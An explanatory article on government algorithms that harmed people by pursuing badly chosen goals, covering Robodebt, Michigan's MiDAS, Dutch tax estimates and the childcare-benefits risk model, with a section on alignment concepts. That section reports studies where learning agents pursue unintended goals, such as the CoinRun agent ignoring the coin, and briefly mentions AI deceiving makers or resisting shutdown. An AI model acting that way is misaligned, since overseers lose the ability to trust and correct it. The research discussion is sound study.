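# Public-sector algorithms that did harm by following badly chosen goals

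## What it means for a system to follow its goal and still do harm

Governments use algorithms to decide who owes money, whom to investigate, which patient gets a donated liver and which job seeker gets help. An algorithm here is any written procedure that a computer carries out, from a few lines of arithmetic to a model trained on millions of records. Some of these systems have harmed many people while doing what their owners set them up to do. The best known are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which charged welfare recipients with debts calculated from averaged income, and the system behind the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which tax officials demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits. A common explanation is that the goal was at fault, because officials chose the wrong thing to measure or attached the wrong penalty to it, and the computers carried out that choice.

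In an invented example, a benefits office pays income support to 50,000 households, and the ministry tells it to reduce overpayments. Nobody can observe overpayments directly, because the office would already have stopped any it knew about, so managers count the debts it raises against recipients. For years caseworkers read each file and raised about 2,000 debts a year, of which 1,800 were correct. Then the office buys a program that compares each household's bank deposits with its declared income and treats any surplus above $500 as hidden earnings, even if the money was a loan from a sister, a refund, or a transfer from the household's own savings. In its first year the program raises 11,000 debts, of which 4,400 are correct.

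The office measures performance by counting debts, and by that measure performance has risen more than fivefold. The program has also found more true overpayments than the caseworkers did. But 6,600 households have received a demand for money they do not owe, up from 200. These are false positives, cases flagged as wrong that are in fact correct. The hit rate, the share of flagged cases that have the suspected problem, has dropped from 90% to 40%. The managers' count does not reflect these errors because it includes false debts as well as true ones. It would be a poor measure even if every debt were real. If the office redesigned its forms so that people reported their income correctly, overpayments and debts would fall, and the managers would appear to be doing worse.

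### From purpose to penalty

Several separate choices lie between the ministry's wish and the letter on the doormat, and different people may make them.

| Link in the chain | What it is | In the invented office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public purpose | What the system is for | Pay each household what the law allows |
| Objective | What the system is set to achieve or maximise, as written into its rules, formula or training | Raise debts, the more the better |
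| Formula or target variable | The calculation, or, in a predictive model, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict | Deposits minus declared income |
| Decision rule | The step that turns a calculation or score into an action | A surplus above $500 triggers a debt notice |
| Penalty | What then happens to the person | Full repayment plus a 10% surcharge, taken out of future benefit |
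| Correction | How anyone finds and undoes an error | The household has 28 days to produce bank statements, or the debt stands |

The office relies on two proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. Deposits stand in for earnings, and debts raised stand in for overpayments. Each proxy introduces a different error, and the errors add up. How much a false positive hurts depends mostly on the last two rows. If the $500 surplus led only to a phone call from a caseworker, the household would spend ten minutes explaining the sister's loan. When the office adds a surcharge and puts the burden of proof (the duty to produce the evidence that settles the matter) on the household, the same wrong number can cost a family its rent money. And if managers do not subtract successful appeals from the count, they have no reason to learn from them.

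Turning a purpose into an objective is unusually hard in public services. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) report on an eight-month study of a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, in which they sat in on 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. They argue that outcomes such as risk and need are "poorly and inconsistently defined" in child welfare, and that the administrative data behind the predictions are often badly collected. They also report a concern that the risk tools common in the field aim to minimise risk and leave out whether a child's life gets any better. A child-welfare agency has no single measure of success comparable to a shop's takings, so somebody has to choose one.

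### Telling a bad goal from other failures

A specification error is a fault in the stated objective, so that meeting the objective does not serve its purpose. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, call this goal misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines it as a training objective that fails to capture the designers' intentions or values.

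Specification errors differ from most other failures in that perfect execution of the instructions would still have caused the harm. This was true in the benefits office, where the sister's loan would count as earnings even if every line of code were correct and every clerk honest.

Now suppose that the program also misreads dates and counts each December deposit twice. That is a software bug, because the code departs from its instructions, and perfect execution would eliminate it. If a clerk uses the program to look through a former husband's bank deposits, that is misuse, and perfect execution would rule it out too, because the instructions never allowed it. Real failures have a mix of causes, so it is more useful to ask how much of the harm came from the instructions than whether any of it did. If fixing the date bug would have prevented 600 of the 6,600 false debts, the other 6,000 come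 from the instructions.

The test is ambiguous about what counts as "the instructions". If the ministry's order was to recover overpayments within the law, and the law forbids an agency to treat a loan as income, then carrying out that order perfectly would have harmed nobody, and the harm looks like the result of bad implementation. If the instructions are the formula, the threshold and the letter template, the harm follows directly from them. It makes more sense to start from the formula, because that is what the computer applied to 50,000 households. The legal question still matters, but a rule can be both unlawful and badly aimed, so finding it unlawful does not show that its goal was sound.

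Goal misgeneralization arises only in systems that learn. The stated objective is right and the training rewards it, but the system learns to pursue something else, which becomes visible only when conditions change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that score well. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since a player who maximised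 it perfectly would have fetched the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) widened the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of ability. In one example, they showed Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then does a sum. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

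Researchers have since moved from single demonstrations towards prediction. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put maze-running agents through more than 100 different training sequences, each rewarding them for reaching objects of a certain colour and shape. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in over 250 unfamiliar settings. The training did not require the agents to choose consistently in these settings, but a simple ranking of the objects predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through a second stage that rewarded something else.

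Goal misgeneralization concerns how training turns a correct objective into a learned one, so its remedies are more varied training situations or better training methods. These would not help the benefits office, whose stated objective is itself the problem. A fixed formula like the office's cannot misgeneralize, because it never learned a goal. A trained fraud model might, but the idea is hard to apply there. Langosco and colleagues point out that failures of goal and failures of ability are hard to distinguish in ordinary prediction, and a model that only produces a risk score (a number ranking cases by their estimated chance of error or fraud) shows little behaviour from which an observer could infer a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that a system could have both problems, an imperfect objective and bad generalization from it.

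### Measures under pressure

Economists and social scientists had described what happened to the office's debt count decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control, a remark that Takeda and Ueda cite in a study of Japanese monetary data. Goodhart was talking about central banks. In an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets, and that he meant the "law" as a joke. The popular version is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, which FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist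 Donald Campbell, is that pressure to meet a target also corrupts the activity being measured. Where American police forces had to show a high share of solved crimes, burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more old burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The management scholar Steven Kerr described the employer's side of the problem in 1975 as the folly of "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

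Goodhart's law closely fits the invented office. The number of debts raised was a fair guide to actual overpayments while caseworkers raised debts only after reading files. It stopped being one when the office bought a program that pushed the number up. Kerr's complaint would apply even if the number had remained a fair guide, because the ministry hoped for prevention but rewarded collection from the first day.

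*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) offers a good reply to Kerr. It argues that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A benefits office has to pay people quickly and check their claims, so a gap between what it rewards and what it hopes for proves little by itself. But the arrangement depends on something else protecting the unrewarded goal, such as professional pride or an appeals body with real power. In the old office, the caseworker protected it by reading the file, and the program removed that step.

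### Fixed rules and systems that maximise

People often describe a harmful system as "optimising" the wrong thing, but they use the word for two different kinds of system. Robodebt was a fixed rule that put each person's figures through the same arithmetic. Any maximising was done by the people who chose the rule and set its targets. Other systems do maximise something in the mathematical sense. Training a predictive model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions of the target variable match the records as closely as possible. An allocation formula may rank patients to produce the largest expected total of some benefit.

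Both kinds of system can have an objective. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes an agent as pursuing a goal wherever that description is useful, and treats the boundary as fluid and dependent on context. By that loose standard, a formula used to pursue debts has an objective.

A fixed rule is easier to check in advance than a system that maximises an objective. A critic can find the fault in a fixed rule by working out on paper how it treats one household with irregular deposits. A maximising system's objective can look reasonable to everyone involved, and the fault may lie in the particular solution its search finds.

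### Whose goal

So far we have assumed that the office's purpose is whatever the ministry says it is. Korinek and Balwit's main distinction concerns that assumption. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation.

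Direct alignment can fail at any of three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and get the system to implement it without bugs. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. In one version, Mark is dismayed, and the case is a failure of direct alignment because he specified too narrow a goal. In the other, the code and the damage are the same, but Mark does not change course when he learns of the effect. This is a failure of social alignment because the system achieved what its operator wanted at other people's expense.

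The benefits office case can also be described in both ways. If the minister is horrified by 6,600 false debts, the ministry set the wrong goal by mistake and will presumably want to change it. If the minister reads the figure and renews the contract, the program works well enough for its operator, and specifying the operator's wishes more accurately will not help the households. The same code can fit the first description until the minister learns of the complaints, and the second afterwards.

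Because people disagree about so much, Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned only when its choices contradict a preference that society generally shares. A system that demands money from people who do not owe it clearly meets this definition. But voters disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may trouble to catch one dishonest one, so the definition does not settle that question.

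Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which society itself creates, runs and controls the system, so that the two kinds of alignment become one problem. A ministry in a democracy is supposed to come close to this ideal, since it acts for the public, including the people who get its letters. When it falls short, the usual remedies are weaker. Korinek and Balwit would use laws, taxes and rights to sue against a private operator, but when the state is the operator, another part of the state, such as a court or an auditor, has to restrain it. They add that informal social norms affect governments and corporations only through the people who work there. *Demanding and Designing* (2021) similarly argues that if a company's business model is somewhat out of line with human needs, its AI will hardly be better, and that some demands for alignment are really demands on the business model or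 on the market's regulator. The same argument applies to a government agency with a savings target instead of a business model.

### The case for narrow tools

One reassuring view of AI is that narrow tools with goals set by people are safe without any work on alignment. Its prominent advocates hold a more careful version. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told a conference in Lisbon that "we can create an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI", provided nobody builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any task better than a person.

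Anthony Aguirre (2025), the institute's chief executive, develops this position in *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. A program with only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions, is unlikely to become a rival to its users. People stay centrally involved in what a tool does, and where it acts alone, engineers can guarantee limits on its scope, ideally by mathematical proof. The argument seems right for the risks it addresses, since a debt formula will not deceive its makers or resist a shutdown.

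In his chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that being a tool does not make a system inherently safe. He also ties the benefits of intelligence to "wisely chosen goals" and warns against inappropriate automation, giving judicial matters as one example. These qualifications matter a great deal in government. A formula like Robodebt's is among the safest systems in Aguirre's scheme, because it has no generality, learns nothing, and can be switched off by officials. But officials need a reason to switch it off, and in the invented office, the official with that power gets a monthly report that gives the number of debts raised but not how many were false.

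## Estimated income treated as fact: Robodebt and similar schemes

The invented benefits office treated bank deposits as earnings, and Robodebt made a similar substitution with tax records. It took a person's total earnings over a long period, often a whole year, and used them to decide what the person must have earned in each fortnight. But Australian law ties income support to what a person actually earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing this fortnight gets the full payment even if they earned well three months ago, because the payments exist to help people when they have little money.

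The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, paid these benefits through Centrelink and ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. "Robodebt" is the scheme's nickname, and Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, lists four official versions, starting with a manual process. The second, the Online Compliance Intervention, was the automated system that caused a public outcry in late 2016. The Royal Commission itself, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the way DHS used averaging did not give accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act.

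### From tax record to debt notice

barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, reproduces most of the inquiry's overview. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the inquiry had referred for possible corruption, also describes the calculation. The two accounts give much the same sequence.

1. DHS sent the Australian Taxation Office a file of people who had received a welfare payment in a given year, along with some debtors and partners. The tax office matched them to the pay that their employers had reported and returned the records.
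2. Software compared each employer's figure with the income that the person had declared to DHS. For the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, the comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments.
3. DHS wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain the gap.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights under review. This is income averaging.
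5. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the payment for a fortnight, DHS treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.
6. DHS took the money out of the person's current benefit or demanded a repayment plan. If a former recipient did not respond, it sent in debt collectors, and it could also seize a tax refund.

The fourth step could produce false debts for people who answered truthfully as well as for people who did not reply. The first letter asked recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned, and some did so because the amount was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that DHS would then spread that amount over the dates the employer had given. Those dates often covered much more time than the person had worked, because employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year.

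Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, worked full time for the first six months of a financial year and then left work to study. She claimed Austudy, a student payment, only for the second six months. The system spread her wages over all twelve months, so she appeared to have been earning while she claimed the payment.

Averaging was the usual outcome in practice, although officials said they used it only when recipients had not taken the chance to supply better information. During the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many of the others had left the benefit system years earlier, and the letters went to old postal addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts that relied on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the Online Compliance Intervention.

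### The checks that disappeared

Data matching and income averaging both predated Robodebt. DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but under the earlier process a mismatch led to an investigation. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to provide more exact pay details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

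Under Robodebt, recipients had to do most of this work. The welfare lawyer Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that DHS had the legal power to demand payslips and bank records. The department nevertheless left people to obtain these documents themselves. Some of the earnings were five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

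The department also removed its internal checks. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to compare the automated result with evidence the person or employer had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

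The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme hired the consultancy Deloitte to reconstruct the process. The commission's *Publications* page lists a Deloitte report on the use of data and automation, and process maps showing how data moved between the two agencies and how DHS turned it into debts, before and during the scheme. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner, reported a lack of proper governance, controls and risk management. She also told the inquiry that people will trust an automated system only if its designers put "human agency" at its centre, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission agreed that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm.

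Staff handled cases in the 2015 pilot and the manual version of the scheme, but they too relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when recipients did not reply. Officials offer little protection if they are instructed to accept averaged income. Recipients had been safer under the older process because officers obtained their actual pay figures.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, defended the calculation. The Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* calls the debts accurate given the information available to the Department of Human Services, but says the quality of information on which the department was prepared to decide had changed. On that view the arithmetic was correct, but the department had stopped looking for information that would have changed the result.

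### The arithmetic

Let *Y* be the annual income and *f* the free area, which is the amount a person can earn before the payment starts to fall. Let *t* be the taper, the share of each further dollar that comes off the payment. For each fortnight on benefit, the calculation is then:

- averaged income = *Y* ÷ 26
- payment due = full payment − *t* × (averaged income − *f*), or the full payment if averaged income is below *f*
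- debt = payment made − payment due

The total debt is the sum over all the fortnights on benefit. A simplified example has a full payment of A$500 a fortnight, a free area of A$150 and a taper of 50%. (The real rules were more complicated, and included credits that let students and job seekers keep more of what they earned.)

A student works for 10 fortnights at A$1,500 each while off benefit, earning A$15,000. For the other 16 fortnights of the year, the student claims benefit and truthfully declares no earnings, so the correct debt is zero. Averaging divides the A$15,000 by 26 and assigns A$577 to every fortnight, including the 16 on benefit. That is A$427 above the free area, the A$150 a student can earn before benefit is reduced. The formula cuts each payment by half the excess, or about A$213, which adds up to about A$3,415 over 16 fortnights. With the 10% penalty, the alleged debt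 is A$3,757.

The size of the false debt depends heavily on the employment dates. If the employer had reported the 10 fortnights of work precisely and the software had used those dates, all the income would have fallen outside the benefit period and there would have been no debt. If the employer had listed the student as employed for 20 fortnights, 10 of them on benefit, the average income would have been A$750 a fortnight and the false debt A$3,000.

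The formula treats other people quite differently. The table applies the same simplified rules to the student and three other invented recipients.

| Recipient | Gap between tax record and declared income | True debt | Debt from averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student: earns A$1,500 in each of 10 fortnights off benefit and nothing in 16 on benefit; declares correctly | A$15,000 | A$0 | A$3,415 |
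| Shop worker: on benefit all year, earns A$400 every fortnight; declares A$200 | A$5,200 | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| Fruit picker: earns A$800 in each of 10 fortnights on benefit and declares nothing; then has no income for 16 fortnights off benefit | A$8,000 | A$3,250 | A$788 |
| Cleaner: on benefit all year, earns A$600 in 13 fortnights and nothing in 13; declares correctly | A$0 | A$0 | Not selected |

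Averaging is exactly right for the shop worker because the income was steady. It would also work reasonably well for someone who stayed on benefit all year and whose earnings varied a little but always stayed above the free area. The formula would reduce the payment too much in some fortnights and too little in others, and the errors would cancel.

The fruit picker gains from averaging, which moves most of the undeclared income into fortnights when there was no benefit to reduce, so DHS would recover less than a quarter of the true debt. Averaging can also understate a debt because of the free area. If the cleaner had declared nothing, the true debt would be A$2,925, but averaging would find only A$1,950, because it also applies the free area to income it assigns to the 13 fortnights when the cleaner earned nothing.

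Averaging can err in both directions, but the way DHS selected cases makes it unlikely that the errors balanced out over hundreds of thousands of people. People declare earnings to the department only while they are on benefit, so what they earn at other times appears in the tax record but not in the department's. This is why the student has the largest gap in the table despite having done nothing wrong. The cleaner's income also varies a lot, but the cleaner declared all of it, so there is no gap for DHS to find.

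Selecting people by annual discrepancies therefore picks out both those who under-reported and those who worked while off benefit, and averaging works worst for the second group. DHS also looked for discrepancies before Robodebt, but an officer could tell the student from the fruit picker by finding out when each had worked. Robodebt had some rules meant to allow for people's varied circumstances, but they cannot have gone far enough, given that Amato's case is almost exactly the student's.

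The comparison may also have been one-sided. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS checked each fortnight separately for any amount by which the average exceeded what the person had declared. If the cleaner forgets to declare A$260 from a single job in a fortnight with no other earnings, the true debt is A$55. The annual average is now A$310 a fortnight, which is more than the cleaner declared in 13 fortnights, and those fortnights alone produce a debt of A$1,040. The other 13, in which the cleaner earned more than the average, would more than cancel this debt if the department counted them, but on a literal reading of the Commission's account it did not.

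### How few people had steady incomes

How often averaging gives the wrong result depends on how much people's incomes vary. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher at the Australian National University, studied this in a *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, using departmental data for 2010–11 to 2018–19. The study covered the payments received by about 91% of the people whose records DHS reviewed for discrepancies between 2016 and 2019.

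Almost nobody had a steady income. In a summary that Austaxpolicy republished, Whiteford gives the share of recipients with earnings whose income was stable over the financial year:

- less than 3% of people on youth payments
- about 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, or Austudy
- 5% to 10% of people on parenting payments

Among people with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by more than A$200. At a 50% taper, an error of A$200 in income changes a fortnight's payment by A$100.

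Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. In 2015–16 nearly 1.2 million people received Newstart at some point, although only 783,000 were on it when the year began, and there were about 325,000 exits during the year. Anyone who leaves benefits for a job, or claims them after losing one, is likely to receive wages and benefits at different times in the same tax year. Governments had wanted people to move in and out of work like this and, according to Whiteford, had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work.

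These figures show that a yearly average does not describe a typical recipient's earnings. The number of false debts can't be worked out from them, because averaging an uneven income can still produce roughly the right total, as it does for a year-round recipient whose earnings stay above the free area. The figures also cover recipients in general, and the people DHS selected probably had less even incomes, since working while off benefit was one way to be selected.

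### Scale and harm

*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) reports that DHS sent letters to more than a million people and raised debts against 433,000, about 2% of Australian adults. When the government abandoned averaging, it refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

Nobody knows the total value of the false debts. The sums the government refunded or cancelled, which people often treat as that total, cover every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, including those of some people who really had been overpaid. The Royal Commission said that if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. That figure also counts debts with an unreliable basis, and recalculating from payslips might have confirmed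 a few of them.

Some errors had nothing to do with averaging. The online system occasionally deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Better testing would have prevented these ordinary software faults, but the system would still have averaged Amato's wages.

The debts fell on people with little money to spare. Some took out loans, sold their cars or used up savings to pay, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. Schneider adds that some felt pressure to withdraw their retirement savings early. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before DHS began to withhold part of their payments. To collect from former recipients, the department could order the tax office or a bank to hand over money, and it generated most of these orders automatically. It could also stop a debtor from leaving the country.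 Many people first heard of a debt when a private collector contacted them.

The debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount, which made a wrong debt hard to contest. This lack of explanation also wronged people who did owe money, because they could not find out how much they owed or why. Some of them may have owed less than it cost the government to recover the debt.

Rhys Cauzzo, a young man in Melbourne, died by suicide in January 2017, about ten weeks after a debt collection company began to pursue him for A$17,000. The collectors had sent him six letters and called him 13 times, according to Royal Commission findings reported by The New Daily (2023). The government later reduced the debt to zero. The inquiry knew of other people with alleged Robodebts who had died by suicide. AAP News' *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that some of the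 deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but neither department responsible for the scheme then reviewed how it raised debts.

### Concession and compensation

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt from other evidence to bring it to nil and end the case without a ruling on averaging. The same approach did not work in the second case, *Amato*. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and soon afterwards it settled *Amato*. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged tax-office income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The common statement that a court ruled the scheme illegal is therefore only loosely right, because the government had conceded the point.

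The refunds that followed in 2020 returned people's own money, while a separate class action sought compensation. The government settled the class action for A$112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement mostly covered lost interest. Aidone reports that about 45% of recipients got less than A$100.

The Royal Commission then uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account, and lawyers won an appeal. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

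The claimants may still be waiting for compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that payment was due before the end of 2026, and there appears to have been no report by early December that it had begun. Without a change in the law, compensation could have counted as income and reduced a claimant's other benefits. Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments in September, according to OPAX's legislation-tracking page, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over the payout.

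The scheme did not even save money. In 2023, before the second settlement, Murray and colleagues estimated that it had cost the government A$565 million.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had already introduced a similar but harsher system in October 2013, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check unemployment claims against employers' wage records. Employers reported wages quarterly, but claimants received benefits weekly. When a claim seemed to conflict with the wage records, MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks.

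This "income spreading" averages earnings over a shorter period and fails in the same way. A worker who earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses the job has no wages for the remaining eight weeks. Income spreading assigns US$500 to each of those eight weeks, so the worker appears to have claimed unemployment benefit while employed. The shorter period limits the damage, since wages from January cannot affect a claim in June.

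MiDAS then went further than Robodebt by determining whether the claimant had committed fraud. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person didn't reply, the system could make a finding of fraud without human review. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a missed message is very weak evidence of that. A claimant could have to repay the benefits and owe a penalty of up to four times their value, plus interest, which the state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

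Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS has a measured error rate. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and found that 93% were wrong. This rate is more informative than a count of successful appeals, which leaves out everyone who gave up or never knew they could appeal. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The rate also doesn't distinguish errors caused by income spreading from those caused by unanswered questionnaires or other faults.

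The agency also reviewed 31,206 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their error rates is not a reliable measure of the effect of human review. Still, a 44% error rate for accusations of fraud is terrible, and staff involvement did not prevent false debts in Robodebt's pilot either.

A federal lawsuit ended in a 2017 settlement that barred the agency from making fraud findings by computer alone. Claimants also sued for damages in state court, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it could not be liable, holding that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. A few months later, the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle the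 case.

### Dutch estimates for late filers

The Dutch tax office also overestimated people's incomes, though not by averaging them. In 2022 it sent estimated tax bills and fines to about 79,000 people who had neither filed a return nor answered two reminders. About 14,000 of them then filed, and government inspectors found that the office had overestimated the income of 90% of this group (Darroch, 2026, *Tax office criticised for overestimating income for late payers*). Their estimated bills averaged €12,609, while the correct average was €3,958, and 60% owed nothing or were due a refund.

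The share of overestimates among all non-filers was probably lower than 90%, because people whose estimate is too high have more reason to file a return than people whose estimate is too low. But even if the office overestimated nobody outside the group of 14,000, the roughly 12,600 overestimates within it would still make up about one in six of all the estimated bills.

The case for estimating income is stronger here than it was in Robodebt. If a tax office didn't estimate the income of people who refuse to file, they could avoid tax by refusing, and a low estimate would still reward them. But the inspectors pointed out that many non-filers are ill, have trouble with Dutch or cannot obtain the documents they need, and a higher bill does not help them to file. Outside the tax system, the estimate can also raise what someone has to contribute towards their long-term care or put them above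 the income limit for legal aid.

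## Risk scores and all-or-nothing repayment: the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The tax office that overestimated late filers' incomes also helps Dutch parents pay for childcare, through a department called Toeslagen ("benefits"). For years Toeslagen treated thousands of parents as frauds on little or no evidence, stopped their benefit and demanded back money they had already spent. The affair became public in 2018, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

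Toeslagen used a predictive model to pick out applications for employees to check. The model scored people differently by nationality, and people often describe the scandal as the work of a discriminatory algorithm, but the model never calculated a debt or cancelled a benefit. After the model selected an application, employees applied the all-or-nothing rule, under which a family that could not prove a small part of its childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Parents whom the model had never selected faced the same rule.

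### Paid first, checked later

Parents can claim the benefit if they work or study and use a registered childcare provider. The state covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and a third for those with high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights analysis of the scandal. Parents pay the rest.

Toeslagen pays in advance, using the income and hours of care that parents report. The law gives it eight weeks to start paying, which is too little time to check an application first, as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains in its July 2020 report on the affair, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. After the year ends, Toeslagen works out the final amount, and parents repay any excess. Someone who gets a pay rise in June or cuts their childcare hours in September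 can owe money without having done anything wrong.

Advance payment makes sense for families who could not afford to pay a nursery every month and wait a year for a refund. But it means parents have already spent the money when Toeslagen asks for it back, and the families with the lowest incomes have usually received the most.

### What the model learned to predict

Toeslagen ran its "risk classification model" every month from April 2013 to November 2019, separately for childcare benefit and rent benefit. The state secretary for finance explained how it worked in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Toeslagen wanted to find mistakes while it was still paying the advance, before they grew into large debts.

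In 2013 employees trained the model on applications that Toeslagen had already reviewed by hand and found correct or incorrect. The target variable was therefore whether a reviewer had found an application incorrect, not whether the parent had committed fraud. Features that were more common among the incorrect applications raised the score. If errors were more frequent when a family lived more than 10 kilometres from its childcare provider, for instance, a longer distance raised the score. Some features lowered the score, and those that separated correct from incorrect applications more clearly carried more weight.

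Toeslagen later retrained the model on thousands more cases, some selected by the model itself and others drawn from a random sample.

Reviewers' findings did not reliably show whether a family had received too much. The state secretary acknowledged that reviewers wrongly corrected the benefit when parents did not send in documents or when Toeslagen failed to record them properly. If those corrections went into the training data as incorrect applications, as seems likely, the model partly learned to recognise people who had trouble with paperwork. The random sample would not have solved this, because the same kind of reviewer judged those cases too.

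Each month the model gave every pending application a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen told the data protection authority that it reviewed nearly everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list as far as staffing allowed, so a parent's chance of being checked depended partly on how many reviewers were available that month. The authority also heard that the top 100 applications went to staff, but the number must usually have been higher, since the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in under seven years, or more than 300 a month.

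### Who scored highest

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare they included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number and ages of the children, the type of care, and whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. No single indicator was enough to produce a high score.

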